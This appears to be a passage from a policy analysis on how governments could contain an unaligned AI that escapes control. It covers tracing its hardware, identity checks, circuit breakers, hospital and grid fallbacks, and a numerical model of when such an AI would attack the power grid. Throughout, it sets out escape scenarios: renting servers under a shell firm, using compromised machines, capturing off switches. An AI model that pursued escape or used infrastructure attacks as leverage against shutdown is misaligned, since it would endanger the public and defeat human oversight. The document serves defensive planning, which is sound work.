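*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists measures that governments could develop before an emergency. One is a way to find the hardware a rogue AI is running on, for instance by tracing its internet addresses or detecting text it has written. The paper concedes that this could be effectively impossible. Nobody knows whether last-resort measures, such as shutting down parts of the grid, would work against an AI that has spread to personal computers, so the paper leaves them as a subject for research.

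Other measures would slow the AI's spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job sites could check that each customer is a real, identified person. Governments could look for security flaws before the AI finds them and run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with it. In the shared data center, the AI rents its servers in a small software firm's name, so identity checks might catch it, but only if the provider looked beyond the firm's paperwork. The checks would not stop the AI from using machines it had broken into.

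The paper also recommends circuit breakers for systems such as the stock market, the power grid and supply chains, so that a failure caused by AI does not spread from one part to the rest. The same breakers would contain the damage from a strike on an AI, and they would help people whether or not the AI believed a threat to strike it.

Much of this depends on knowing where the powerful chips are. The paper finds no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers. Gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centers would take significant effort. There are no working prototypes of chips that verify their own location or of models that can run only on particular hardware. Such models would be especially useful here because an escaped copy could not run on a rented server beside the hospital's.

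### Fallbacks and spare capacity

The defenders can also leave the AI where it is and make people less dependent on the building. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of Ukrainian electricity companies by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A hospital can similarly go back to paper records, but its staff will work more slowly and make more mistakes, particularly if they have never practiced.

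Fallbacks also need their own means of communication. Participants in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. A hospital's fallback plan would then be of limited use if staff needed email to carry it out.

A fallback also has to last long enough. Suppose the defenders cut the power line serving the shared data center and its neighborhood, and the data center has enough diesel for three days. If the neighborhood's clinics and home ventilators have batteries for only one day, officials will be under great pressure to restore the power before the AI's servers stop. If the batteries last five days, officials could probably keep the power off until the servers stop.

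Spare capacity that is enough for accidents may be far too small for a deliberate shutdown. Suppose ten hospitals use 100 servers each, and an accident almost never hits more than two of them at once. A shared reserve of 200 servers then covers nearly every accident at about a fifth of the cost of duplicating everything. But if the defenders shut down the cloud region that all ten hospitals use, eight get no replacement servers. The reserve must also be closed to outsiders, or the AI could rent it first.

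Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They want to deter conflict between states on the way to artificial general intelligence, and a country whose AI can survive an attack has less reason to panic. This advice could backfire if the AI is unaligned, because spare data centers and easy transfers between them would also help it survive a strike. It would be better to concentrate resilience in the services people need.

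The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, payment companies and other financial firms to keep backups and recovery plans, and to have an exit strategy for outside computing services that support their critical functions. In the EU, the payment company in the shared data center would therefore have to plan for leaving its provider. But an orderly move can take months, so a firm could comply and still be unable to process payments the day after an emergency shutdown. The act also doesn't cover hospitals or power companies, whose failure is more likely to kill people.

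A stricter measure is to limit how vital services use AI. A city could require that no single model serve more than three of its ten hospitals, so that withdrawing one model would disrupt at most three. This would work less well if all the models ran in the same cloud. The city could also bar AI from certain tasks, such as controlling ventilators.

Such a ban gives up whatever good the AI would have done. Suppose that banning an AI from a diagnostic task leads to ten more deaths a year, and that the chance of having to shut the AI down in any year is 1%. The ban would have to save 1,000 lives in a shutdown to make up for those deaths, unless it also makes an attack less likely. Requiring a well-practiced fallback might provide most of the same protection while letting hospitals use the AI the rest of the time, although the drills would take up staff time that patients also need.

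### What separate sites would cost

Governments could require companies to run their most capable AI in buildings with their own power supply and no other tenants. The legal duty to separate military from civilian systems lends some support to such a rule. In a crisis, defenders could then cut off a whole site without first working out which racks belonged to whom. But the rule would bind only the companies, so an AI that escaped could still rent servers beside a hospital's unless other providers kept it out.

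A site reserved for advanced AI may leave some machines idle, while a shared data center can rent the same machines to a shop during the day and a research group at night. Separate generators and cables add further cost. As with a remote site, this spending doesn't help people who use the AI over the network.

Concentrating the most capable AI in a few places also creates new single points of failure. If a country has four such sites, one flood or faulty update could disable a quarter of its most capable AI, including some that the defenders use. An unaligned AI that took over a site would gain a great deal of computing power without breaking into thousands of other machines. An intruder who captured the emergency off switches could also shut down the defenders' AI just before an attack.

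The most troubling drawback is that an AI with its own infrastructure has less to lose when people's systems fail. In the earlier model, the AI doesn't attack the grid if its expected loss from a strike (qL) plus its loss from its own attack (K) exceeds its gain of 30. The following comparison of three arrangements assumes that the AI has copies abroad, so it would lose only 30 in a strike (L = 30).

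| Arrangement | Harm to people from a strike (H) | Expected loss from a strike (qL) | Loss from its own attack (K) | Total | Above 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared site, no fallbacks | 80 | 6 | 25 | 31 | Yes |
| Separate site with its own power | 10 | 27 | 2 | 29 | No |
| Shared site, people have fallbacks | 30 | 21 | 25 | 46 | Yes |

In the first case, the AI holds back mostly because of what it would lose by attacking. Moving it to a separate site makes the threat of a strike far more believable but removes nearly all of this restraint, so the AI attacks. If it could lose 100 in a strike instead of 30, the threat would easily deter it at the separate site. Separation is therefore riskiest when the AI has copies that the defenders can't reach, because they limit what it can lose in a strike.

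The third arrangement does best with these numbers because the hospital has its own backup if the AI's infrastructure is shut down, while the AI still depends on the public grid and the technicians who maintain it. A government that has to choose between paying for the hospital's generator and approving a private power plant for the AI should therefore pay for the generator first.
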